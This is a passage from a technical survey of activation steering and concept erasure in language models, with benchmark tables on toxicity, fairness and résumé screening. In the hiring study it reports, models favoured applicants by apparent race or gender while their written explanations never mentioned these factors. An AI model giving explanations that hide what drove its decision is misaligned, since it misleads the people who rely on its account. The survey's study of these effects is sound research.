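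Applying a one-sided map requires knowing which activations belong to the source. For gender, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the label from the activation, with 96.8% accuracy, and moved only the activations it labelled male. If the errors were unrelated to where an activation lay, an error rate of about 3% in both groups would leave roughly 6% of the gap between the averages, by the earlier arithmetic for wrong labels.

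They tested the maps on Bias in Bios, the collection of online biographies covering 28 professions. They moved the men's representations onto the women's, then trained a logistic regression to predict each person's profession. The first number in each cell is the root mean square, over the professions, of the gap between women's and men's true positive rates, and the second is accuracy. LEACE is the concept erasure method mentioned earlier.

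| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155, 79.9% | 0.168, 67.6% | 0.143, 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137, 79.7% | 0.093, 67.0% | 0.133, 79.5% |
| Matching averages | 0.141, 79.7% | 0.094, 67.0% | 0.139, 79.7% |
| Matching averages and covariances | 0.093, 78.5% | 0.070, 66.0% | 0.085, 78.3% |

Matching averages alone barely reduced the gap for BERT and Llama. Matching both averages and covariances reduced it by 40% or more on all three models and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. It also broke up clusters of same-gender biographies. Afterwards, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is close to chance.

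A second test used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, labelled as positive or negative. The researchers varied how strongly dialect was associated with sentiment in the training data. Without an edit, a stronger association produced a larger gap in true positive rates between the dialects. Moving the representations of the Standard American English tweets onto those of the African-American English tweets removed this dependence, and here matching only the averages worked about as well as matching both averages and covariances. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, the edit reduced accuracy only from 75.9% to 75.1%. When 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive, accuracy after the edit was 63.5%, presumably because the classifier could no longer use dialect to predict sentiment.

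Both tests closely resemble fairness repair, because the classifier learned from edited data. The third experiment edited a model's activations while it generated text. GPT-2 large wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings used to test for toxic output. The researchers applied the map at every step where the activation was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one, and recorded the toxicity of the worst continuation for each prompt. The average worst score fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with the plain shift and to 0.29 when the map also matched covariances.

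The text became less fluent. Perplexity, the usual measure, is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. It rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the shift and to 30.7 with the full map. DExperts, a rival method that needs extra training, did better on both measures, with a worst score of 0.21 and a perplexity of 27.2. The maps were fitted to the activation at the last token of each sentence but applied to activations throughout the text, which the paper suggests is one reason for the modest results. Fairness repair avoids this mismatch when the new records contain the same columns as the old ones.

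### One entry at a time

The full map is hard to estimate. Each activation in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 2,304 entries, so its covariance matrix contains about 2.7 million distinct numbers. Steering researchers often have only a few hundred example sentences. With fewer sentences than entries, the formula for A can't be used because it involves inverting a matrix that has no inverse.

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each entry its own map. Its method, Activation Transport, averages each entry over the tokens of a sentence and pairs the source and target values by rank, as Feldman and colleagues do with test scores. The main version, Linear-AcT, then fits a straight line through the pairs, which matches each entry's average and approximately its spread to the target's. A simpler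 version, Mean-AcT, only shifts each entry to match the average. Rodríguez and colleagues show that several earlier steering methods apply the same kind of shift but choose the vector differently.

Like column-by-column repair, Linear-AcT cannot remove a difference that lies only in how entries vary together. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that treating entries as independent is a simplification, made to save computing time and memory. The full map in *Representation Surgery* does match correlations between pairs of entries.

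Steering several layers raises another problem that seldom arises in fairness repair. An edit at one layer changes the input to the next, so a map fitted to the next layer's original activations no longer matches the activations it receives. Activation Transport therefore fits the first layer's maps, runs the sentences through the model with those maps applied, fits the second layer's maps to the new activations, and so on.

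The user sets the strength λ as in geometric repair, with the transported value in place of the fully repaired one. Unlike in most steering methods, a strength of 1 corresponds to full repair, though only for each entry separately. An experiment with seven concepts, such as football and clouds, supports this reading. At λ = 1, a language model acting as judge found the intended concept in 87% of Gemma's sentences, and at higher values the concept faded and the text got worse. Mean-AcT worked best at a strength of about 2.5.

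For toxicity, the researchers gave two models 1,000 prompts and counted the continuations that a classifier labelled toxic. Linear-AcT cut the toxic share from 4.2% to 0.6% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.8% to 1.35% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama. The closest earlier method, ITI, which shifts activations in a direction found by a linear probe, reduced the toxic shares to 0.7% and 1.6%. Mean-AcT did as well as Linear-AcT, reducing them to 0.5% and 1.4%, so matching the spread of each entry brought no visible benefit on this task.

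On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, Linear-AcT raised Gemma's accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0%, slightly more than Mean-AcT, which raised it to 25.1%. On Llama, Linear-AcT raised accuracy from 25.5% to 33.2%, and Mean-AcT raised it to 32.9%.

### Training all the layers together

Fitting layers in sequence still ignores each map's effect on later layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) train all the maps at once in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, later published at NeurIPS as *LinEAS*. LinEAS keeps a separate straight line for each entry. For every entry at every edited layer, it measures the squared Wasserstein distance between the steered toxic activations and the unsteered non-toxic ones. It then adjusts all the lines together to reduce the sum of these distances, which includes any mismatch that a change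 at layer 3 causes at layer 10.

The paper used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations on 2,546 deliberately difficult prompts. For the last column, the researchers instead retrained a small add-on to the model by reinforcement learning, using the same classifier to provide the reward and later to score the results. The bottom row gives the time needed to fit each method.

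| Model | Unsteered | ITI | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.1 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 18.6 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 25.2 | 20.7 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 6.6 |
| Time to fit | – | 4 s | 16 s | 564 s | 5,940 s |

LinEAS clearly beat Linear-AcT on Gemma, but the two were close on the other three models. LinEAS lowered MMLU scores by a point or less. The paper describes its results as often on par with reinforcement learning, which is fair for Gemma and for the smaller Qwen model on the easier RealToxicityPrompts. On the difficult prompts, however, reinforcement learning left far less toxicity in the three models other than Gemma. The reward gave reinforcement learning an advantage, since it could learn patterns specific to the judge's scoring.

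Toxicity scores need a check on fluency because a model that produces gibberish will rarely produce anything toxic. In one of the other baselines, adding a difference-in-means vector at every layer of DeepSeek reduced toxic continuations of the easier prompts to 0.07%, apparently the best result. But it also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.5 to over 1,000, and the model stopped producing usable language.

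LinEAS can also add a penalty that encourages it to leave most entries unchanged. On Qwen 7B, it could edit about 1% of entries and reduce toxicity by roughly the same amount, with slightly better perplexity and MMLU scores. But it still maps each entry separately, so it shares Linear-AcT's weakness in handling differences in correlation.

### Deciding which activations to move

Activation Transport and LinEAS normally apply their maps to everything the model processes, toxic or not. In the example with averages of 4 and 1, the full map moves the average of the toxic values to 1, as intended, but it also moves the average of the non-toxic values from 1 to −0.5 and halves their spread. The two groups remain as easy to tell apart as before because the map is invertible. Their distributions match only if the map leaves the non-toxic values unchanged, as a group-aware map would.

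Two later methods try to decide case by case whether to steer. One of them, *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), trains classifiers at several layers to detect undesirable content. When they detect it, the method transforms the activations of attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens. How well the steering works therefore depends on the detectors, much as group-aware repair depends on group labels.

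*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) instead computes a strength between 0 and 1 for each activation and can learn it together with the LinEAS maps. Training on the toxic examples alone failed because the objective did not discourage intervention, so the learned strengths were close to 1 for every input. The method therefore adds a penalty for changing activations that should stay as they are. This penalty is simple to compute because it compares each activation with its own original, without matching distributions.

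### Many vectors or one

A single Gaussian may poorly describe a concept that takes several forms. Insults and threats are both toxic, for example, but may occupy different regions of a model's activations, and a single vector moves both in the same direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHaRS, which divides each set of activations, toxic and non-toxic, into clusters. It then solves a small transport problem to decide how much of each toxic cluster to send to each non-toxic one. Each toxic cluster gets a displacement vector, from its centre to the average of the centres that receive its members. CHaRS moves a new activation by a mixture of these vectors, weighted towards those of the nearest clusters.

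CHaRS works on whole vectors instead of treating each entry separately, as Activation Transport does. But CHaRS assumes that matched clusters have equal covariances and only shifts them, so differences in correlation within the clusters remain. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving each cluster its own spread in each entry. This didn't help, possibly because they had too little data to estimate the spreads.

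They compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts:

| | Toxic: unsteered | Toxic: Linear-AcT | Toxic: CHaRS | MMLU: Linear-AcT | MMLU: CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 51.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

The gain on Gemma is one or two continuations in a thousand, while the gains on Llama and Qwen are larger. On each of the three models, CHaRS had a slightly lower MMLU score and a slightly higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than Linear-AcT, although Abdullaev and colleagues write that it does not reduce general ability relative to Linear-AcT. Stronger steering could explain both the lower toxicity and the slightly worse results on these two measures. The toxicity experiment also lacks a comparison with plain difference-in-means steering, which is equivalent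 to CHaRS with a single cluster.

Makarov made that comparison in *One Vector or Many?* (October 2026), and first proved that the transport plan matters less than one might expect, because it doesn't change the average displacement. Suppose the toxic activations form two equal clusters centred on 10 and 6, and the non-toxic ones form two equal clusters centred on 3 and 1. The overall averages are 8 and 2, so difference-in-means steering subtracts 6. Sending 10 to 3 and 6 to 1 gives displacements of −7 and −5. Sending 10 to 1 and 6 to 3 gives −9 and −3, and sending both clusters to 2 gives −8 and −4. The average displacement is −6 in all three cases, the same as the steering shift.

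This holds for any clusters and any transport plan, as long as the average weights each cluster by its size. The plan must move all the toxic activations and fill all the non-toxic clusters, which fixes the average starting point and the average destination. A clustered map can therefore differ from a single vector only when an activation's mixture gives some cluster more or less weight than that cluster's share of the data.

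With the default settings in the CHaRS code, the mixtures barely differ from those shares. The code finds four clusters among averages of whole texts. These averages lie close together and far from any token, so a token is about equally far from all four clusters. Makarov found that the average push differed from the difference in means by 0.7% to 2.7% of its length. At one strength, the two methods produced identical text for about half the prompts.

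Makarov then ran the original CHaRS code at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, an IBM model, and compared it with Mean-AcT using equivalence tests. Unlike ordinary significance tests, these can give positive evidence that two methods perform alike. The two methods were equivalent in all eight tests, within margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. Makarov did not test Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, where CHaRS had its larger gains, so those gains may be real.

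Makarov got different behaviour by fitting 32 clusters to individual tokens and making the weights favour the nearest clusters much more strongly. At a strength of three times the difference in means, the ordinary vector left 50 toxic continuations out of 3,000 on Gemma and 128 on Granite, while the new map left 26 and 30. Average toxicity was 39% lower with the map than with the vector on Gemma, and 61% lower on Granite. At the same strength, the map made Granite's text less fluent, with a perplexity 17% higher than the vector's. But the vector would have needed a greater strength to match the map's toxicity, and its text would then have been less fluent than the map's on both models.

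The advantage on Granite also appeared with other toxicity classifiers. On Gemma, it was only 9% with one classifier, and there was no significant difference with another. Makarov also chose the settings partly from pilot runs on the same prompts, which may have made the new map look better than it is.

It is also unclear whether treating tokens differently produced the gain. Makarov built a control from the same 32 clusters that pushed nearly every token the same way. At the same strength, this control left about 30% less toxicity than the ordinary vector, so much of the benefit may come from finding a better single vector. Makarov also did not test whether matching each toxic cluster with its nearest non-toxic one would work as well as optimal transport.

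The new map was sensitive to a term in the transport problem that blurs the plan, spreading each toxic cluster over many non-toxic ones. With as much blurring as the CHaRS code uses, the text broke down into repeated fragments at high strength. As with DeepSeek, the toxicity score alone would not have shown this. One continuation, mostly full stops and the word "the", scored 0.002.

### Steering a compressed model

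A steering map can go out of date when the activations change, just as a fairness repair can when the applicants change. One common cause is quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. Makarov compressed the two models to 8 bits and to 4 bits per parameter and refitted the maps on the compressed models. With the milder weighting of the CHaRS code, 4-bit compression moved a clustered map's average push by 11% to 13% of its length. It moved the difference in means by almost the same amount, as expected from the identity. 8-bit compression moved both by only 2% to 3%.

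Steering still worked on the compressed models. At strength 3, the 32-cluster map removed 88% to 92% of their toxicity and kept its advantage over the ordinary vector. Refitting the map on the 4-bit models did not significantly improve on reusing the map from the original model. However, the confidence intervals don't rule out that reuse leaves more toxicity than refitting, by up to 14% of the amount the ordinary vector leaves. Compression had a clearer effect on toxicity without steering, which was 12% higher in the 4-bit version of Granite than in the original.

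## Concept erasure and the information that survives it

Steering maps that move toxic activations onto non-toxic ones change how a model writes. Concept erasure instead aims to make it impossible to tell from the activations whether a concept was present. The best-understood erasure methods remove the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, but leave most other differences between the two groups in place.

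### Word embeddings and repeated projection

Early work dealt with word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed vector. Words used in similar ways get nearby vectors, so the vectors pick up stereotypes in the training text. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a remedy now known as hard debiasing. They found a gender direction from the differences between the vectors for pairs such as "she" and "he", then removed the component along that direction from the vectors for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse" and "engineer".

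Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that such debiasing methods mostly hide the bias. They examined two that had greatly reduced bias by the methods' own definition, and found that the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. "Nurse" can lose its link to "she" but remain close to "receptionist" and other stereotypically female jobs, and a classifier can use those neighbours to recover the stereotype.

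*Null It Out* (2020) addresses the related problem that several directions may each partly predict the same attribute. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and deletes the component of every vector along the classifier's weights. It then repeats both steps on the resulting vectors, with a new classifier each time.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can take many rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that deletes the direction between the two groups' averages. The single projection worked about as well against linear classifiers and changed the remaining relations between words less, although INLP did better on one standard test of word associations.

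A small example shows why INLP needs several rounds. Suppose an activation has two normally distributed entries. The first averages 1 for men and −1 for women, and the second averages 0 for both. Within each group, both entries have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The best linear classifier gives the first entry a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −0.5, because the second entry helps cancel noise in the first. This classifier is wrong about 12% of the time. Deleting the component along its weights leaves part of the difference between the averages, so a new classifier is wrong about 35% of the time, still better than the 50% expected from guessing. Deleting the first entry, which holds the whole difference between the averages, raises the error to 50% in one step.

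### Linear guardedness and the least change

*LEACE* (2023) defines data as linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, including the squared error and the logistic loss used to fit most linear probes. The paper proves that data are linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same average vector.

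One half of the proof follows from convexity. Averaging a linear predictor's outputs within a class gives its output at the class average, and replacing varied outputs with their average cannot increase a convex loss. The predictor therefore does no better than it would if every member of a class were equal to the class average. If the class averages coincide, it does no better than a constant guess. The other half shows that if the averages differ, tilting the constant guess slightly along the difference lowers the logistic loss, so the constant guess was not the best.

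Equal averages also mean that every entry has zero covariance with the label. Many maps achieve this, including one that replaces every activation with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine map that achieves it with the smallest average squared change. For two classes it comes down to

new x = x − d × (w·(x − μ)) ÷ (w·d), where w = Σ⁻¹d

Here d is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The general version "whitens" the activations so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, deletes the directions that correlate with the label, and then reverses the whitening.

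In the two-entry example with groups of equal size, LEACE leaves the second entry unchanged and replaces the first with half of the second. This is the best linear prediction of the first entry from the second when the person's group is unknown. Setting the first entry to 0 would also equalise the group averages, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.75.

The difference in the number of dimensions deleted is larger in real models. To remove part-of-speech information (18 tags such as noun and verb) from the language model BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE deleted 17. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

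The guarantee covers the data used to fit the map. He and colleagues show that, on new data, the remaining squared difference between the averages grows with the number of entries in the activation and shrinks with the number of fitting examples. A map for activations with thousands of entries therefore needs many fitting examples before the guarantee is useful in practice.

### When steering is LEACE

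Steering researchers had been using a similar edit without this theory. To remove a concept, they often project it out instead of adding a vector:

new h = h − (h·s) × s

Here h is the activation, s is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and h·s measures how far h extends along s. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this edit is a special case of LEACE when the activations average zero, their covariance matrix is the identity, and s has length 1.

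With two classes, w equals d if the covariance matrix is the identity. If the overall average is also zero, μ disappears and the LEACE formula becomes x − d × (d·x) ÷ (d·d). Rescaling d to length 1 turns this into the steering formula.

Real activations rarely meet the first two conditions. The edit still equalises the averages, because the whole difference between them lies along s, but it changes the activations more than necessary. The length of s matters more than those two conditions, because if s has length 2, the edit subtracts four times the component it should, which reverses the difference between the averages and triples its size.

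Subtracting twice the component reflects each activation, which swaps the two classes. The reflection is invertible, so a new probe finds the concept as easily as before. Because the swap works in both directions, requests for motorcycles produced horses when Gaintseva and colleagues used it to turn horses into motorcycles in an image generator. Their own method, MidSteer, gives the source concept the target's covariance with the activations and leaves the target in place. In a test that switched toxicity to helpfulness in Llama 2 7B, MidSteer cut the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 at the highest strength in the main results. Ordinary steering at that strength left toxicity at 0.380 and badly damaged text on unrelated subjects.

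### A difference in spread

Suppose one entry of an activation is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but its variance is 1 for women and 4 for men. The data are linearly guarded, so a linear probe fitted in the usual way gives everyone the same score.

A probe that uses distance from zero does better. If it labels people as men when |x| exceeds 1.36, the point where the two curves cross, it correctly labels 83% of women and 50% of men. That is a balanced accuracy of 66%, the best any predictor can achieve with this entry. With ten independent entries like this one, the best predictor has a balanced accuracy of 93%.

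Equal averages don't guarantee equal selection rates, even under a simple cut-off. A rule that accepts everyone above 1 accepts 16% of women and 31% of men, a ratio of 0.51, which fails the four-fifths rule. *LEACE* lists statistical parity of linear classifiers among its equivalent conditions, but this can only refer to the classifiers' average scores, not to the share of people above a threshold.

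The remaining difference matters because edited activations usually feed into a nonlinear network. Many networks contain units that pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise. If one unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to |x|, which averages 0.8 for women and 1.6 for men. The difference in spread has become a difference in averages, which a linear probe on the next layer can detect. Whether a particular network computes |x| depends on its weights, and the guarantee for the edited layer does not prevent it.

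### Methods that try to remove everything

To prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering a concept, a method has to match the groups' entire distributions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* introduces LEOPARD, which deletes a chosen number of dimensions and keeps those in which the groups look most alike. It measures similarity with the maximum mean discrepancy, which, with the kernel it uses, is zero only for identical distributions. Training minimises a sample estimate of this discrepancy, so the evidence that the concept is gone is experimental. One version applies LEACE first, because a small discrepancy does not guarantee that the groups have equal averages.

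Because LEOPARD can only delete, it would have to discard the whole entry in the variance example. A group-aware map could instead halve the men's values and preserve the order within each group.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the unwanted attribute. Each network is also trained to keep its output dependent on the original representation and, if task labels are available, on those labels. If the dependence on the unwanted attribute were zero, no classifier could recover the attribute, but training uses estimates of the dependence. Akbari and colleagues therefore tried to recover the attribute with ten classifiers and reported the most successful.

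Their caution was justified. Neural-network probes scored at chance on the output of a simplified version of the method, while a support vector machine reached about 80%. After the researchers compressed the representations, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine. The simplified method had left the attribute in the representations, and the neural probes had missed it because they were hard to train.

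Saillenfest's MUtE more closely resembles a data repair method. In each round, it rotates all the activations, then replaces every entry with the value of the same rank in a standard bell curve, ranking entries within each class. The second step is Feldman and colleagues' repair with a different common distribution. The rotations address the weakness of repairing one column at a time. In the earlier example of two groups whose test scores had correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, a 45-degree rotation turns the opposite correlations into differences in spread between the groups, which the ranking step can remove.

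Saillenfest proves that the classes converge to one distribution, assuming a perfect predictor of each activation's class. MUtE needs a predictor because it uses a different map for each class. Saillenfest also shows that the mistakes real predictors make prevent exact convergence, so the practical version relies on tests.

When the autoencoder of Simai and colleagues (October 2026) is used for erasure, it uses concept labels only in training. An encoder turns the activation into a code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't have to contain it, and training penalizes dependence between the two. Their theorem assumes that the code is independent of the concept, that reconstruction is perfect, and that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept. The last assumption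 is false if, for example, profession correlates with gender. In a simulation, small violations of it caused only small losses.

On BERT's representations of online biographies, the autoencoder reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, close to the 54% that comes from predicting that everyone is a man. It kept profession accuracy at about 74% without using profession labels. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them.

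### Correlation makes erasure expensive

Akbari and colleagues measured how the loss of task accuracy from erasure depends on the association between the concept and the task. They used tweets labelled by sentiment (happy or sad) and by dialect (African-American or Standard American English), with dialect as a proxy for race. In the 80% split, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets were in African-American English. The table gives the accuracy of sentiment predictions as Obliviator made race harder to predict.

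| Accuracy at predicting race | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

When race and sentiment were unrelated, reducing race accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point. At the 80% split, it lowered sentiment accuracy by almost 15 points, mostly after race accuracy had fallen to 75%.

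Akbari and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. But some accuracy would be lost even with perfect estimates, if the test data have the same split. Suppose half the tweets are happy, including 80% of the tweets in African-American English and 20% of those in Standard American English. A classifier that uses race-free features must label the same share of each group happy. If it labels half of each group happy, it mislabels at least 30% of the tweets, and no other share does better, so its accuracy cannot exceed 70%, however well it detects sentiment. The limit is 80% at the 70% split and 90% at the 60% split.

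The accuracy lost to erasure also depends on the model. On the biographies, when Obliviator had the profession labels, it could erase gender from a DeepSeek model's representations with only a mild loss in profession accuracy, but the loss was larger with BERT. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the trade-off comes from how a particular model entangles the concepts, rather than from a link between them in the world.

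He and colleagues found a related conflict in linear erasure. Their main example is a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

Suppose a linear score is one point higher on average when the lung has collapsed, with or without a tube. Before erasure, the average score is 0.77 points higher for images with a tube, only because more of them show a collapsed lung. Linear guardedness requires the average to be the same with and without a tube, so after erasure the score must be 0.77 points lower on average for images with a tube than for other images with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use that difference to help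 detect the tube.

The offset also makes the diagnosis harder. If the score originally separates collapsed from healthy lungs by two standard deviations, it ranks a collapsed lung above a healthy one 92% of the time. That rate falls to about 63% under He and colleagues' formula when the collapsed lung has a tube and the healthy one does not.

In general, if the task and the concept are associated, a representation that keeps a linear signal for the task cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each task outcome. The experimental results are consistent with this. After LEACE, an attacker with only the representations detected tubes less well than someone with only the diagnosis, so an ordinary audit would have passed the representations. But tubes remained detectable among images with the same diagnosis.

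The alternative from He and colleagues removes only the differences within each diagnosis, much as Langbridge and colleagues repair data within each level of education. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost to LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. The method deliberately leaves the link between tube and diagnosis in place.

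### How much a perfect eraser could keep

Perfect erasure also limits how much information a representation can retain, regardless of the task. Simai and colleagues show that a representation independent of the concept can retain at most the information that an activation contains beyond the concept label. Reaching this maximum requires a map that loses no information within each group and gives all groups the same distribution.

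There may be no one-to-one map that makes the groups' activation distributions equal. Suppose each group has three possible activations, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% for women and a third each for men. No one-to-one relabelling can make these distributions equal, so an eraser would have to merge some activations or assign outputs at random.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies when the maximum is attainable and proposes a function that guarantees perfect erasure. The function assumes a known distribution over a finite set of representations, which the paper acknowledges may be hard to estimate from little data. According to Saillenfest, the function reaches the maximum when the groups' distributions are the same up to a reordering of their points, which is not the case in the example.

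Estimating a suitable eraser from data may be harder than showing that one exists. *LEACE* conjectures that, unless one knows in detail how the data arose, no practical method can protect against every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data. In the worst case, the activations could encode the concept cryptographically, and an eraser would have to find information that no known method can efficiently decode.

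### Recovery in later layers and after retraining

Later layers may recover a concept that was erased at one layer, either from a nonlinear trace, as in the |x| example, or from tokens that the edit missed. *LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. Like Activation Transport, concept scrubbing fits its maps in order, each to the activations that the earlier edits produce.

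The paper tested scrubbing by removing part-of-speech information from seven language models. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions had no effect. For Pythia 6.9B, it rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 of a model that predicts from token frequency alone. These models clearly depend on the linear information that scrubbing removes. But part of speech is a very broad concept, and the paper calls for tests on narrower ones that also check whether behaviour changes as expected.

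Erasing parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, however, had only a mild effect before the eighth layer and the largest effect in the eleventh. *LEACE* concludes that the concept's causal influence is concentrated in the eleventh layer. Another possible explanation is that after an early edit, enough layers remain to reconstruct the information the model uses.

Retraining the classifier can undo some of the benefit of erasure, even if the erased representations stay the same. When *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's representations of biographies, the gap between women's and men's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the reduction. The representations were still linearly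 guarded, but that condition does not require equal true positive rates, and the refitted classifier could use whatever correlates with both gender and profession.

Retraining the network itself gives it more ways to encode the erased concept again. *LEACE* suggests scrubbing the concept throughout training, from the start, but leaves open whether the network would get around this by learning to encode the protected attribute in a completely nonlinear form.

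## Editing race and gender out of language models in hiring tests

Karvonen and Marks had language models screen résumés and measured, before and after the edit, how much the applicant's apparent race or gender changed the interview rate. Most erasure experiments measure what a probe can still detect in the edited activations, rather than the model's decisions.

### How the bias came back

The main test used 111 real résumés from information technology. Each résumé appeared under names associated with Black and white men and women, with matching pronouns, and the model output a decision on whether to interview the applicant. The versions were otherwise identical, so a consistent difference in interview rates must come from the names and pronouns.

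Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second ruled out discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups, and mentioned legal consequences. The third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement about equal opportunity. The instructions seemed to work in a bare prompt, where the average racial gap was below 2 percentage points for all four open models (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B).

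Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. With Meta as the employer, Mistral's gap grew from 1.9 points to 11.6. It selected 46% of Black applicants and 34% of white ones for interview, a ratio of about 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had average gaps of 6 to 9 points. The substantial gaps all favoured Black applicants and women. Deleting the diversity-related passages from Meta's text made little difference.

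Asking commercial models to reason before answering shrank the racial gap, but the gap grew again when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The paper describes the gap with reasoning alone as unmeasurable. This seems to understate it, because the paper's tables show an average gap of 3.8 points for GPT-4o with reasoning alone.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in them. Karvonen and Marks also found none when they examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent identity. In one pair, the model called a Black woman's government experience transferable and accepted her, but counted the same experience against a white man and rejected him.

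### The edit, step by step

The edit is a form of affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) developed in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* to control whether models refuse requests. Earlier edits often removed a concept by setting an activation's component along some direction to zero. Marshall and colleagues objected that zero has no special meaning, because typical activations can lie far from it. If two groups' activations average 98 and 102 along a direction, moving them all to 0 changes them far more than moving them to the midpoint, 100. In one model they tested, setting the component to zero produced gibberish. Karvonen and Marks had similar trouble with the Gemma-3 models, so they used the midpoint.

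They took their directions from a separate, synthetic set of prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then divided every entry of the difference by that entry's standard deviation (the whitening step) and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction u. The target b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u:

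b = ½ × (⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the groups' average activations, and ⟨r, u⟩ measures how far r extends along u. While the model runs, the edit replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

It does this at every token and every layer, with one direction for race and another for gender.

For example, let u be (0.6, 0.8), b be 3 and v be (3, 4). Then v extends 5 along u, which is 2 too far, so the edit subtracts 2u and leaves (1.8, 2.4). This extends exactly 3. The same happens to any v, because u has length 1 and so

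⟨v′, u⟩ = ⟨v, u⟩ − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) = b

With two directions, the edit is exact only if they are perpendicular. It subtracts both corrections at once, so if the race and gender directions overlap, each correction interferes with the other.

With whitening, the edit doesn't guarantee even linear guardedness, which the plain difference in averages would have provided. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 2 on one entry and 4 on another, and the standard deviations within each group are 1 and 2. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives 2 for both, so u points equally along both entries. The edit then removes 3 from each original difference, which leaves −1 and 1. If the entries are independent and normally distributed, a linear probe that compares them can still identify the group about 67% of the time. Karvonen and Marks kept the whitening because it reduced the damage to the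 Gemma-3 models' general ability.

### What happens to rank within a group

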